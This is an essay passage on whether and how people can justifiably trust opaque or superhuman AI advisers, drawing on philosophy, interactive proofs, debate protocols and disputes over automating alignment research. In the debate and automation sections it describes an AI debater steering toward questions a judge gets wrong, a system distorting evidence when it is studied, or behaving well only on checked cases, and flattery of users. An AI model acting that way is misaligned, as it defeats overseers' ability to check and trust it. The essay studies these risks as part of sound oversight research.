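2. Only someone who can take responsibility for the work is a proper object of that trust.
3. Nobody can take full responsibility for an opaque AI system, because nobody fully understands how it works.
4. So scientists who depend on such a system have nobody to trust in the way that made their dependence acceptable.

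The good grounds in the first premise come from training, peer review and records that let other experts check the work later. The second premise concerns trust in Baier's sense, the kind that can be betrayed. Koskinen thinks that using ordinary instruments involves this kind of trust. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers, and a biologist who does not understand her microscope can trust its designers.

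For the third premise, Koskinen draws on the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Someone to whom a process is opaque could often learn how it works, but the process is *essentially* opaque to her if, given her nature, she never could. Koskinen holds that many AI systems are essentially opaque to everyone, including their developers. Her example is a small printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that makes image-recognition programs report a toaster whatever else is in the picture. A scientist will probably notice when a program calls a seagull a toaster, but has no way to notice a subtler mistake.

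Koskinen also worries about value judgments. A program that looks for tumours has to balance missed tumours against false alarms. When a colleague chooses that balance, scientists trust that her choice is acceptable, but Koskinen thinks nobody can take informed responsibility for the choices inside an opaque program. This worry seems overstated for a program that only answers yes or no, because its testers can count both kinds of error on known cases and adjust the balance. It is more serious for a system that gives advice in words, because a recommendation to operate may already include a judgment about how much risk is worth taking.

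Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, rejects the third premise. He says that "taking responsibility" for a system could mean either understanding everything relevant about how it works inside, or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He thinks only the second is a sensible requirement. A father is usually liable for the damage his three-year-old son does, although he does not understand what goes on in the boy's brain. And since no researcher fully understands her own mind, Koskinen's standard would mean that nobody could take responsibility even for her own conclusions. Peters adds that the standard may excuse AI companies too easily, and that scientists can often replace an opaque model with a transparent one that does as well. In a later reply, *Living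 with Uncertainty* (2024), he still agrees with Koskinen that science requires trust between people.

Peters's example of the child doesn't show enough, because a father's duty to pay for a broken window is no reason to believe his son's account of who broke it. The example of the researcher is much better, and it suggests that full understanding is the wrong test. But Peters's own test requires that somebody can make sure the system is reliable. Developers can do this for a program that reads scans by comparing its answers with what pathologists find. If nobody can check a superhuman system's answers, its developers cannot take responsibility for them even in Peters's weaker sense.

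### Trust in the people who ran the tests

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers a counterexample to Koskinen. AlphaFold2, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Nobody understands everything it learned in training, yet biologists rely on it. Ortmann argues that their reliance is reasonable if trustworthy researchers have tested the system adequately and the tests compellingly establish that it is reliable in the given context.

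On Ortmann's account, biologists still have to trust the testers, who could be careless or dishonest, in just the sense Koskinen has in mind, but they no longer need to trust anyone who understands the system. This is a good answer to Koskinen's argument, but it depends on the testers having something to compare AlphaFold2's predictions with. In this example they do, because experimenters can determine a protein's shape in the laboratory without AlphaFold2.

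Even with protein structures, researchers can compare only a few of the predictions with experimental results. AI systems have predicted the shapes of over 200 million proteins, while experimenters have determined roughly 300,000. Zakharova (2024) observes in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that researchers largely take AlphaFold's predictions at face value and build further models on them, including in the search for new drugs, with experiments coming much later. That need not be a mistake, since nobody tests every aspirin tablet either. But testing a few predictions supports the rest only if the rest are similar, and with an opaque system it is hard to know what counts as similar.

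### Neither an instrument nor an expert

This difficulty is central to *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede 2022). Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks behind most current AI, but argues that none of the familiar accounts of what justifies them is adequate.

One proposed reason to trust a network is its past success. Engineers test it on examples kept out of its training, and a high score suggests that it will do well on new cases. Duede replies that cases that are rare in the test may be common in use, and that networks with equal scores can behave very differently in practice. Suppose, with invented figures, that two networks each get 9,800 out of 10,000 test scans right, and that 20 of the scans show a rare kind of tumour. The first network gets all 20 right and the second gets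 none. In a hospital where one scan in ten shows that kind, the first would still be right about 98% of the time, but the second only about 88%. Someone who understood how the networks worked might be able to tell them apart despite their equal scores, but the networks are opaque.

Scientists rely on instruments for reasons that do not apply to a trained network. With some instruments, a physical process ties the reading to the thing measured. In a Geiger counter, for example, a passing particle of radiation sets off a cascade of electrons. This kind of link let Galileo trust and improve his telescopes without knowing the optics that explained them. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure whose principles people understand, and in theory a very patient person could do the same sums by hand. No physical process of this kind links a network's answer to the world,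 and although anyone can inspect its arithmetic, nobody knows what principles the arithmetic follows.

The remaining answer is that scientists rely on a network as they rely on an expert. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and other mathematicians reviewed the proof. Duede argues that these are good reasons only because someone can examine the proof. Even if a network has reasons for its answers, he says, nobody can examine them, so Hardwig's chain of authorities never reaches someone who has.

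Goldman would disagree with this last step, because he lets the chain end with a success that a layperson can observe, such as a car that a mechanic has repaired. Duede could answer that the mechanic may fail when a new kind of car comes in. But every expert has this limit, and nobody concludes that an expert's record is worthless. People know roughly where other people go wrong. Cases that are hard for one surgeon tend to be hard for her colleagues, and surgeons can warn a patient whose case is unusual. A network, however, may fail on a picture that any child could recognise, as the toaster patch shows. So Duede's argument supports the more modest conclusion that a good record is weaker evidence about an AI system than about a person.

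Duede hopes that scientists will learn to study neural networks by experiment, as they study other things they do not understand, though in 2022 he thought the methods were not yet robust. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, are less hopeful about medicine and argue that relying on opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high. A doctor who would act on a fairly reliable answer about a skin cream may well need more than that before removing part of a pancreas.

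### When nobody can mark the answers

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek put more weight on past results. They argued in 2018 for what they call computational reliabilism, which builds on the process reliabilism that Kappel also used. As Koskinen summarises it, scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if they can show that it consistently produces reliable results. They can show this in four ways:

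- by verifying and validating the simulation, which means checking that the program does what its designers intended and comparing its results with the world
- by robustness analysis, which means changing inputs or assumptions to see whether the result holds
- by looking at its history of successes and failures
- by drawing on the knowledge of experts

These checks are transparent even though the simulation is opaque. Durán and Formanek add that the checks must be reliable. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán restated the position as externalist, meaning that facts the believer is unaware of can justify a belief.

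Suppose a superhuman system advises a healthy 40-year-old woman to have an organ removed to prevent a cancer that might appear in 30 years. Nobody can check the advice against the outcome now, and even in 30 years nobody will know what would have happened if she had decided otherwise. A very long trial with thousands of women could show whether such advice is good on average, but by then the system would be long out of date. So the system has no relevant track record, and its advice to her can't be checked against outcomes.

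Robustness analysis is still possible. Doctors can reword the question, or change a detail that should make no difference, and distrust a system whose answer changes. But a system that gives the same wrong answer every time would pass this test. Experts can still reject plainly absurd advice. When advice is merely surprising, though, they cannot tell whether the system has made a mistake or has seen something they missed.

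*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025), a study of generative AI in science, similarly concludes that the strategies it describes for making such systems more reliable all require established scientific knowledge of whatever the system is modelling. An externalist can say that the woman's belief is justified if the system is reliable, whether or not anyone can show it. Even if this is right, it does not help her doctors decide whether to use the system.

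Testers could try to extrapolate from the questions that people can mark. If they draw 300 such questions at random and the system gets them all right, its error rate on questions of that sort is probably below 1%, because a system that was wrong 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of a perfect score. But testers cannot include questions that nobody can mark, and those may be harder for the system for the same reason that they are harder for people. Dishonest answers to those questions would also be harder to detect. A surgeon who operates too readily may be careful with the cases that a pathologist will review, so his record on those cases would be weak evidence of how he handles the others.

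### A person and a machine together

In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that an AI system cannot be an expert, however accurate it is, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. They hold that when a person successfully "appropriates" such a system, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. On their view, people should trust the hybrid and, if they have a duty to defer, defer to it. This conflicts with Bjerring and Busch's idea that doctors may become obliged to follow a sufficiently accurate machine.

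How much the proposal helps depends on what the person adds. Koskinen discusses two earlier accounts of combining a person with an instrument. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard require that the person could respond if something went wrong with the instrument. Andy Clark does not, since people do not monitor their own memories either. A surgeon with a superhuman adviser could not meet Palermos and Pritchard's requirement on questions where she would not notice the adviser's mistakes. She could satisfy Clark's account, but then her patient would depend on the machine almost as much as if the surgeon were not there. She can honestly report what the system advised, which has some value, but she cannot vouch for the advice.

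Lange asks how much weight the person should give to the machine. He considers the view that its output should replace the user's own reasons, as Zagzebski holds for human authorities. The argument for it is that if the system reliably does better than you, mixing in your own opinion will make you wrong more often. Lange rejects the view, partly because users are likely to assume that an impressive system has already considered everything they know. He proposes that the output should count as one reason among the user's others. In practice, he says, users should defer to a system with an established advantage except in four circumstances:

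- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system has plausibly not considered.

This amounts to deference with exceptions. In ordinary disagreements, weighing would give much the same result, as it did with the patient's hunch about her doctor's answer.

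The first two exceptions are hard to apply to a superhuman system on questions whose answers nobody can check, because people validate a system and discover its errors mostly by checking its answers. The third needs a rival of similar ability, which would have to be another AI system. The fourth carries over best. A patient who knows that the hospital has mixed up her scan with someone else's has a good reason to reject the system's advice, however capable the system is. Lange suggests that users can also give the system the missing fact and ask again.

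Lange claims that his approach would help human experts keep their skills, because they would have to stay alert for exceptions. This seems optimistic, since a specialist who finds a real exception twice a year gets little practice. He accepts that few current systems would meet his conditions for deference, and thinks narrow, clinically validated systems for medical imaging come closest.

### The dispute over a double standard

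Zerilli and his co-authors would suspect that all this holds machines to a stricter standard than people, and London's examples of aspirin and lithium support that suspicion. Günther and Kasirzadeh defend the stricter standard, at least in some situations.

Koskinen accepts that people often act on decisions made by opaque minds, but she denies that science works this way. A chemist may first think of a molecule's structure in a dream, because her published case rests on evidence that others can examine. For the same reason, Koskinen accepts opaque AI as a source of ideas that scientists then test by other means, but she objects when its output is itself the justification. Peters replies that the reasons researchers give are often rationalisations constructed afterwards, and that some programs can construct similar ones for an opaque model's output.

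Peters is probably right about researchers, but this does not undermine Koskinen's point. An argument that survives checking justifies its conclusion, whatever was going on in the mind of the person who thought of it. The same must then hold for an argument from an AI system, so people who can check the argument do not need to know how the system arrived at it. The question of a double standard therefore matters mainly when there is no argument that people can check.

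London's examples are less reassuring when nobody can observe the results. Doctors could not explain lithium, but they could see whether their patients improved. A treatment that nobody could explain and whose effects nobody could observe would be quackery. It is unfair to reject a well-tested system for being opaque while accepting a surgeon whose judgment is just as hard to explain. But when results can't be observed, it is reasonable to demand more transparency, because there is little else to go on. The same applies to human experts, but they at least have colleagues who can follow their reasoning.

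Another reason to be stricter with machines is that all hospitals using the same system to read scans will get the same mistakes. Surgeons who read scans make different mistakes, so one may notice what another has missed.

### Goldman's five sources for a superhuman system

A layperson may also face two AI systems that contradict each other. Hauswald calls this the "subject/2-AI" problem, and Bell notes that it is nearly identical to Goldman's problem of choosing between two human experts. Goldman's layperson could judge the experts by their arguments, whether others agree with them, and their credentials, interests and track records.

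When one expert keeps answering another's objections, a layperson has indirect evidence of who is right. This evidence is weaker with AI, because a capable system may have a fluent answer to everything and may argue persuasively for something false. Some of it remains, because two systems can try to expose each other's mistakes, and a layperson will sometimes see that one has succeeded. Nguyen's student recognised a better thinker in a similar way, but he could follow the arguments. If the deciding argument is too hard for any human to follow, a listener can only judge how the exchange sounded.

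Agreement among copies of one model, like agreement among the followers of Goldman's guru, is very weak evidence that they are right. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, 8% because of a misconception that every copy shares and 2% because of random slips. A majority vote among many copies will remove nearly all the slips, but the answer will still be wrong 8% of the time, even with a million copies.

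Models from different companies may be more independent, but they could share errors if they learned from much the same text. Suppose two such models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, their agreement makes an answer about 99% likely to be right. If half of each model's errors come from a shared flaw, the figure is only about 94%. Agreement is more useful when one expert has searched another's reasoning for flaws and found none. AI systems could perhaps do this too, but their users would need some reason to think the search was competent and honest.

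A credential requires examiners who have mastered the field, and nobody has mastered what a superhuman system can do. An agency could still certify how a company trained and tested the system, much as a drug regulator can assess a trial without knowing how the drug works. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, argues that trust should depend on properties people can verify, namely demonstrable competence, falsifiability (roughly, that others could show the system to be wrong) and epistemically virtuous behaviour. It also warns that critical review of AI by human peers could become obsolete. We would learn less from even a rigorous examination of an AI system than from one of a person. A medical student who passes her exams can usually do a good deal that they did not cover, and examiners know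 this from long experience of students. They have no comparable experience of AI systems, so a certificate would cover little beyond the tasks tested.

Lange points out that an AI system is free of social and economic pressures and so may have fewer conflicts of interest than a human expert. Its maker is under such pressures, however, and a layperson can often find out what the maker sells. Language models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, which Bell lists among the things that affect whether we should rely on them. A patient considering an operation can test for this by asking about it twice, once as if she dreads it and once as if she is eager for it. This test won't reveal a bias that doesn't depend on how she asks, and comparing systems won't either if every company's system has that bias.

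Track records carry over best, and they can be built faster for AI systems than for people. Testers can put ten thousand questions to a system in a day, whereas a surgeon may need a whole career to do a few thousand operations. If the company then updates the system, though, the record covers only the earlier version. For claims that nobody can check directly, the best hope may be the indirect link that Kitcher described, by which working reactors support particle physics. For example, researchers use predicted protein shapes to look for drugs, and a trial can show whether a drug works. But drugs fail for many reasons, so a failure may not reveal that the predicted shape was wrong. Some questions have no such link, such as whether to prolong the life of a dying patient who can no longer say what she wants. On those, people would probably choose the system that already agreed with them.

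## When a weak checker can test a strong claimant: results from mathematics

People mostly check an adviser by following the reasoning or by waiting to see how things turn out. A patient who doesn't understand her adviser's reasoning and needs to decide now can do neither. Mathematicians and computer scientists have shown that, under certain conditions, a checker much weaker than the claimant can test a claim immediately, without trusting the claimant or redoing the work.

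The simplest case is a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm with pencil and paper that 83 and 97 work, whoever suggested them. The gap in difficulty between finding and checking the factors widens as the numbers grow. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) uses the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on this difficulty.

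P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems that are not in P, which would mean that checking a solution is sometimes easier than finding one, but nobody has proved it.

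A checker can also save work by using a random test. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of A and B, all matrices (tables of numbers) with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying A by B by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. Slides from Georgetown University describe a faster test due to Freivalds. The checker picks a random list of 1,000 zeros and ones. She multiplies B by the list and A by the result, then multiplies C by the original list and compares the two answers. This takes three million multiplications. If C is wrong, the answers differ at least half the time, so a wrong product has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty tests, each with a new random list.

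### Questioning a prover nobody trusts

A pair of factors is a complete argument that fits on a page, but many true claims have no argument that short. If the first player can force a win in a complicated board game, then there is a good answer to every reply the opponent might make, to every reply after that, and so on. A full list of these replies and answers would be too long for anyone to read.

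In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, proposed replacing the written proof with a conversation. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who has little time and doesn't trust him. The verifier may toss coins to choose her questions. The system must meet two conditions:

- An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, with high probability.
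- No prover, however powerful, can convince her of a false claim more than one time in three.

The one-in-three figure is only a convention. If honest provers always pass, the verifier can run the test ten times and reject anyone who fails once, which cuts a liar's chance of passing to about one in 59,000.

The verifier needs both conversation and randomness, according to lecture notes from Georgetown University. If the prover could predict her questions, he could write out the whole conversation in advance, leaving her with an ordinary proof to check. If she used randomness but asked no questions, most experts suspect she would gain little.

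A verifier who can both question the prover and make random choices can check the answers to a very wide range of questions. Adi Shamir proved this in a theorem written as IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of questions that interactive proofs can settle, and PSPACE is the set that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. For any yes-or-no question in PSPACE, even one that would take a computer billions of years, an all-powerful prover can convince the verifier of the right answer in a short conversation. A liar has only a tiny chance of convincing her of the wrong one. Interactive proofs cannot settle any question outside PSPACE. One question in PSPACE is which player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves.

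### Catching a false total

The main tool behind the theorem is the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier check a prover's claim about the sum of a formula's values over a huge number of cases. A small example shows how it works.

In a small example, the formula is g(x, y) = x + 2xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. Arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17, so 24 counts as 7. The four values are g(0, 0) = 0, g(0, 1) = 0, g(1, 0) = 1 and g(1, 1) = 3. They add up to 4, but the prover claims that the total is 5.

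In round 1, the verifier asks the prover to add up the cases for y only and send the result as a formula in X. The right answer is g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + 3X = 4X. The verifier will put 0 and 1 into his formula and check that the results add up to his claimed total of 5. Since 4X would give 0 + 4 = 4 and expose him at once, he sends a false formula that fits his claim, say 5X, which gives 0 + 5 = 5. She also checks that his formula is a straight line, with no squares or higher powers, because the true one has to be.

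She then picks a number at random from 0 to 16, say 6, and tells him that x is now 6. His formula gives 5 × 6 = 30, which is 13 modulo 17, so he has to defend the claim that g(6, 0) + g(6, 1) = 13, when the sum is really 7.

In round 2, the verifier asks for g(6, Y) as a formula in Y. The right answer is 6 + 12Y, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, and the prover needs 13. He sends 6 + Y instead, whose values are 6 and 7, and passes again.

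For the final check, the verifier picks another random number, say 10, for y. The prover's formula gives 6 + 10 = 16. The verifier now uses the original formula for the first time and finds that g(6, 10) = 6 + 120 = 126, which is 7 modulo 17. Since 16 is not 7, she rejects his claim.

The protocol works because two different straight lines meet at one point at most, even modulo a prime. The false 5X agrees with the true 4X only at 0. If the verifier had picked 0 in the first round, the prover's next claim would have been true, and he could have answered honestly from then on. The chance of this is at most 1/17. Otherwise he is still defending a false claim, and he has one more chance of at most 1/17 in the second round. The verifier catches him with probability at least 16/17 × 16/17 = 256/289, so the verifier accepts the false claim with probability at most 33/289, or about 11%.

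With a larger prime there are more numbers to pick from, but still only one saves him. For a prime near a billion, his chance is about one in 500 million. alinush's *The multivariate sumcheck protocol* gives a general upper limit on this chance: the number of variables times the highest power of any variable, divided by the size of the prime. For the prime 17, the limit is 2/17, just above his exact chance. For the 78-digit primes common in cryptography, it is negligible.

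This calculation does not depend on the prover's intelligence. He may have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the verifier works, but he cannot predict a random number she has not yet picked. This is the most encouraging result in the field for the argument from trust in human experts, because it limits the chance of being fooled by any adviser, including a superhuman one.

The verifier saves no work when there are only four cases. With 50 variables there are more than a thousand trillion cases, but she reads only 50 short formulas and evaluates the original formula once. The prover does only a constant factor more work than he would to find the total without proving it (ZKProof, 2020).

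### Two systems argue before a judge

In the final check, the verifier could work out g(6, 10), although the original question was only about zeros and ones, because she had the formula. Now suppose that the total depends on human judgement, for instance on whether a person would call each clause of a contract fair. The verifier can ask the person about any clause, but she has no formula to put a 6 into. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE is false for calculations that consult a black box, which one can question but not look inside. They treat human judgement as such a black box.

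A second prover can make up for the missing formula. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge. Each system states an answer, then they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides who won. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system, Alice, says Alaska while the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If each side always makes its strongest reply, the judge can tell who is right from one line of argument, without hearing everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali.

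A debate can also be about how many prime numbers there are in some range. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Bob challenges this, and she has to say how many are below 50 and how many above. She says 15 and 11, which add up to 26. Bob knows 15 is right, so he challenges the 11, and she has to split that range too. Each challenge halves the range, so after at most seven she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 95 is prime. The judge can see that 95 is 5 times 19. For all the numbers up to 2<sup>100</sup>, a hundred challenges would be enough, and the judge would only have to check the sums and test whether one number is prime.

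Irving and his co-authors proved that, with perfect play on both sides, debate lets a judge with limited time answer any question in PSPACE. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who always rules correctly on the last small question. It also assumes that debaters cannot fake the facts they reveal, since a debate about how a coin landed is useless if the coin stays covered. They call the theorem an analogy and write that debate in practice rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which only experiments can test.

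Debate is a stricter version of Goldman's idea that a layperson can compare two experts by who answers the other's objections. The exchange continues until it reaches something the layperson can judge for herself, so eloquence should matter much less. But the opposing expert has to know which claims to challenge.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

In the debate about primes, Bob could challenge the correct half of the range only because he could count the primes himself. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), ran debates about physics problems with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find, which they call the obfuscated-arguments problem.

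They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has been able to find. A quick test proves that the number has factors, without revealing them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks some number X and claims separately that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't say which without knowing roughly where the factors are. If he could keep answering such questions, he could find the factors.

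Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to spot this particular trick, but they also give a recipe for making others. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. She picks a claim A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. She then defends each in the same way, with new claims whose truth nobody knows. After ten rounds she has 1,024 steps, and only one of them is false.

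A judge who checks 20 of those steps at random has about a 2% chance of finding the false one. The opponent can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a long, correct argument, so the judge cannot tell the two situations apart.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, people can trust debate to settle roughly the questions that the debaters could have answered with an argument written out in full for someone to check. They had hoped that debate could settle many more questions. They think experts are justified in being 90% confident about far more questions than they could settle with an argument that a layperson can verify step by step. Experts rely on concepts that laypeople lack, and they trust those concepts because of experience. A surgeon may be right to see a tumour in a shadow without being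 able to explain the judgement in steps that the patient could check. An AI system that has learned its own concepts from data could be in the same position.

### Repairs and their conditions

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid the problem by requiring the full argument. Alice writes out every step in a form that a person could judge, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge rules only on that step. Bob can find any mistake by going through the steps, because none of them depends on a problem he cannot solve. The three researchers proved that an honest debater can always win this way, with little more computing than the argument itself takes, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

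The result requires that the debaters can write out the whole argument and predict very accurately what a person would say about each step. They may be able to write out an argument about a contract of 10,000 clauses, but perhaps not one for a superhuman insight that takes a million pages to explain.

The result also extends to judgements that vary by chance, since people disagree with one another. In one example, an AI system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects, people look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three quarters. This version works only if small shifts in people's judgements cannot change the final answer much. A constant called K measures how sensitive the answer is, and the number of judgements grows with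 the square of K. For a fixed K the number is constant, but with K equal to 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million judgements of the one disputed step.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement to write everything out. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn. She scores points when Bob's estimates turn out to be wrong in the direction she named, compared first with his own later estimates and finally with a human judgement.

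This takes away the advantage of hiding a flaw. Suppose Alice offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate for it is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, his estimate is off by about one point. Her reward is very small, because she doesn't know where the flaw is and so cannot point to a real mistake in his estimates.

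To win, an honest Alice must know the answers to all the smaller claims herself, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. For example, suppose that 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so a 5% doubt about each study creates at most a 20% doubt about the claim. But in a mathematical proof with 1,000 necessary steps, a 0.1% doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. The paper suggests leaving mathematical claims to a proof checker.

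The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. The protection against a dishonest Alice does not depend on stability, but it holds on average over many questions and does not guarantee the right result in every debate. Bob's computing effort also grows eightfold with each additional claim that Alice makes in a round. If doubts can grow fourfold at each of ten levels, as in the drug example, trainers might need around a million debates before the scores become useful. The theorem was wrong in an earlier version of the paper, which defined stability incorrectly. Three of the authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

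Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question the need for a second AI system. Debate assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful, which they think may not be realistic. They show that one untrusted prover is enough if the result would stay the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. If a lying prover would have to falsify more than 5% of the answers to change the result, a verifier who checks 100 of them at random will catch the lie more than 99% of the time. An interactive proof can confirm that the prover asked the right questions. One prover is also enough if the black box behaves like a simple formula, as in the sum-check example. Some of their protocols rely on cryptography and so protect only against provers with limited computing power. No such method can work for every calculation, because when the result depends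 on every answer, the verifier has to check them all.

Medical advice often does not meet this condition. A recommendation to operate may be supported by many findings and still be worthless if the scan belongs to another patient.

### The dispute over checking and producing

These theorems concern precisely stated questions. Researchers who worry about advanced AI have argued for years about whether checking is also easier than producing in other kinds of work. Much depends on the answer, because many of them hope that AI systems will do AI safety research and people will check it.

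Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, doubts that people could look at a superhuman system's plan and tell whether its consequences would be good. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI systems do what people intend), gives a counterexample from computer science to the idea that checking is easier than producing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Wentworth sees the same pattern in ordinary purchases. Someone who orders software can see that it runs but may not be able to tell whether it has security holes. Checking can be harder because a producer can keep to methods he understands, while a checker has to deal with whatever the producer sends.

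Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal and the paper on obfuscated arguments, thinks research is usually easier to check than to produce. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and investigators often expose a fraud with a fraction of the work that went into it. His answer to the counterexample is that a checker who cannot tell whether a program stops can reject it and ask for a clearer one.

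This is a good answer, and it is how the verifier behaves in an interactive proof. She can leave claims unsettled as long as she avoids accepting false ones, and the honest prover has to make the truth clear to her. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato also prove a version of the common belief that finding facts about a program is harder than checking proposed ones, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*. Wentworth replies that asking again does not help against someone who is trying to get a bad answer past the checker. The sum-check protocol does work against such a person, but only because there is a proof that false answers rarely pass. Nobody has a similar proof for research papers, so the two sides disagree about how many bad papers look good. The share of errors that peer reviewers catch is relevant evidence, though it comes from papers by human authors.

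Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) makes the dispute more tractable by distinguishing between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who cannot judge a piece of research may still learn how the system behaves on tasks people can check, or study what happens inside it, and use this to decide how far to trust it on the rest. His hard case for judging outputs is ordinary online workers evaluating new research in string theory, a branch of theoretical physics. He thinks studying a system's behaviour could be extremely powerful here, provided the system is not deliberately distorting the evidence. A surgeon who takes special care with the cases a pathologist will review raises the same worry.

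Carlsmith expects some kinds of research to be harder to evaluate than others. Anthropic, for example, has set up research problems around ten ways in which AI models misbehave, such as giving in to a user's mistaken belief, with a metric for measuring progress. Conceptual work has no such metric, so people can evaluate it only by thinking about it, a method that *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes as "comparatively underpowered".

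Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that the plan could fail even if no AI system sabotages the work. Alignment research includes many tasks with no clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically wrong, so the results would contain errors that nobody notices. People could then deploy a dangerous system because a safety assessment convinced them it was safe. If the paper is right about human judgement, Christiano's comparison with reviewing papers is too optimistic for these tasks, because reviewers would share the errors they are supposed to catch.

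### Conditions the theorems do not supply

A University of Waterloo course teaches that "You can only verify what you have specified." The verifier in the sum-check example had a formula, and "the total is 5" had an exact meaning. The patient wants to know whether she should have the operation, and nobody has a formula for that. The answer depends on how she weighs a longer life against months of recovery, and on facts about her body that no one has written down. If the doctors replace her question with a precise one, such as whether the operation raises the average survival of patients like her, a proof can settle only the new question.

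*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, extends the sum-check protocol, a kind of interactive proof, to the rounded arithmetic that computers normally use. With methods like this, a hospital might verify that a company ran its advertised program on a patient's scan. That would rule out one kind of fraud, but it would not show that the program's advice was good.

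A proof that an honest strategy exists also doesn't provide the strategy. The proof for prover-estimator debate constructs Bob's estimates using a procedure that has to consult the true answers at every step, so nobody could carry it out. It shows that a good Bob exists and is not much more complicated than Alice, but experiments are needed to find out whether training would produce him.

The weakest assumption is probably that the judge is reliable. All the results on debate need a judge who answers the last small question correctly, or whose mistakes are few or random enough not to affect the result. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open what happens when the judge is simply wrong about some questions. Suppose she is right about 95% of small questions. If the debate ended on one of them at random, she would be misled one time in twenty. But a debater trained to win will learn which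 questions she gets wrong and steer towards them. If most of his false claims can lead to such a question, her 95% accuracy gives almost no protection.

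## Field studies of clients who cannot judge the service

A dishonest debater gains by steering towards questions that the judge gets wrong. Mechanics, dentists and taxi drivers have a similar opportunity, because they often know much more than their clients about what the client needs. Economists call their services credence goods. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added this category to Phillip Nelson's earlier classification of goods. Buyers can judge clothes by inspecting them and wine by drinking it, but a driver whose car runs again after a repair still doesn't know whether it needed the new engine he paid for.

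### When a seller has no reason to cheat

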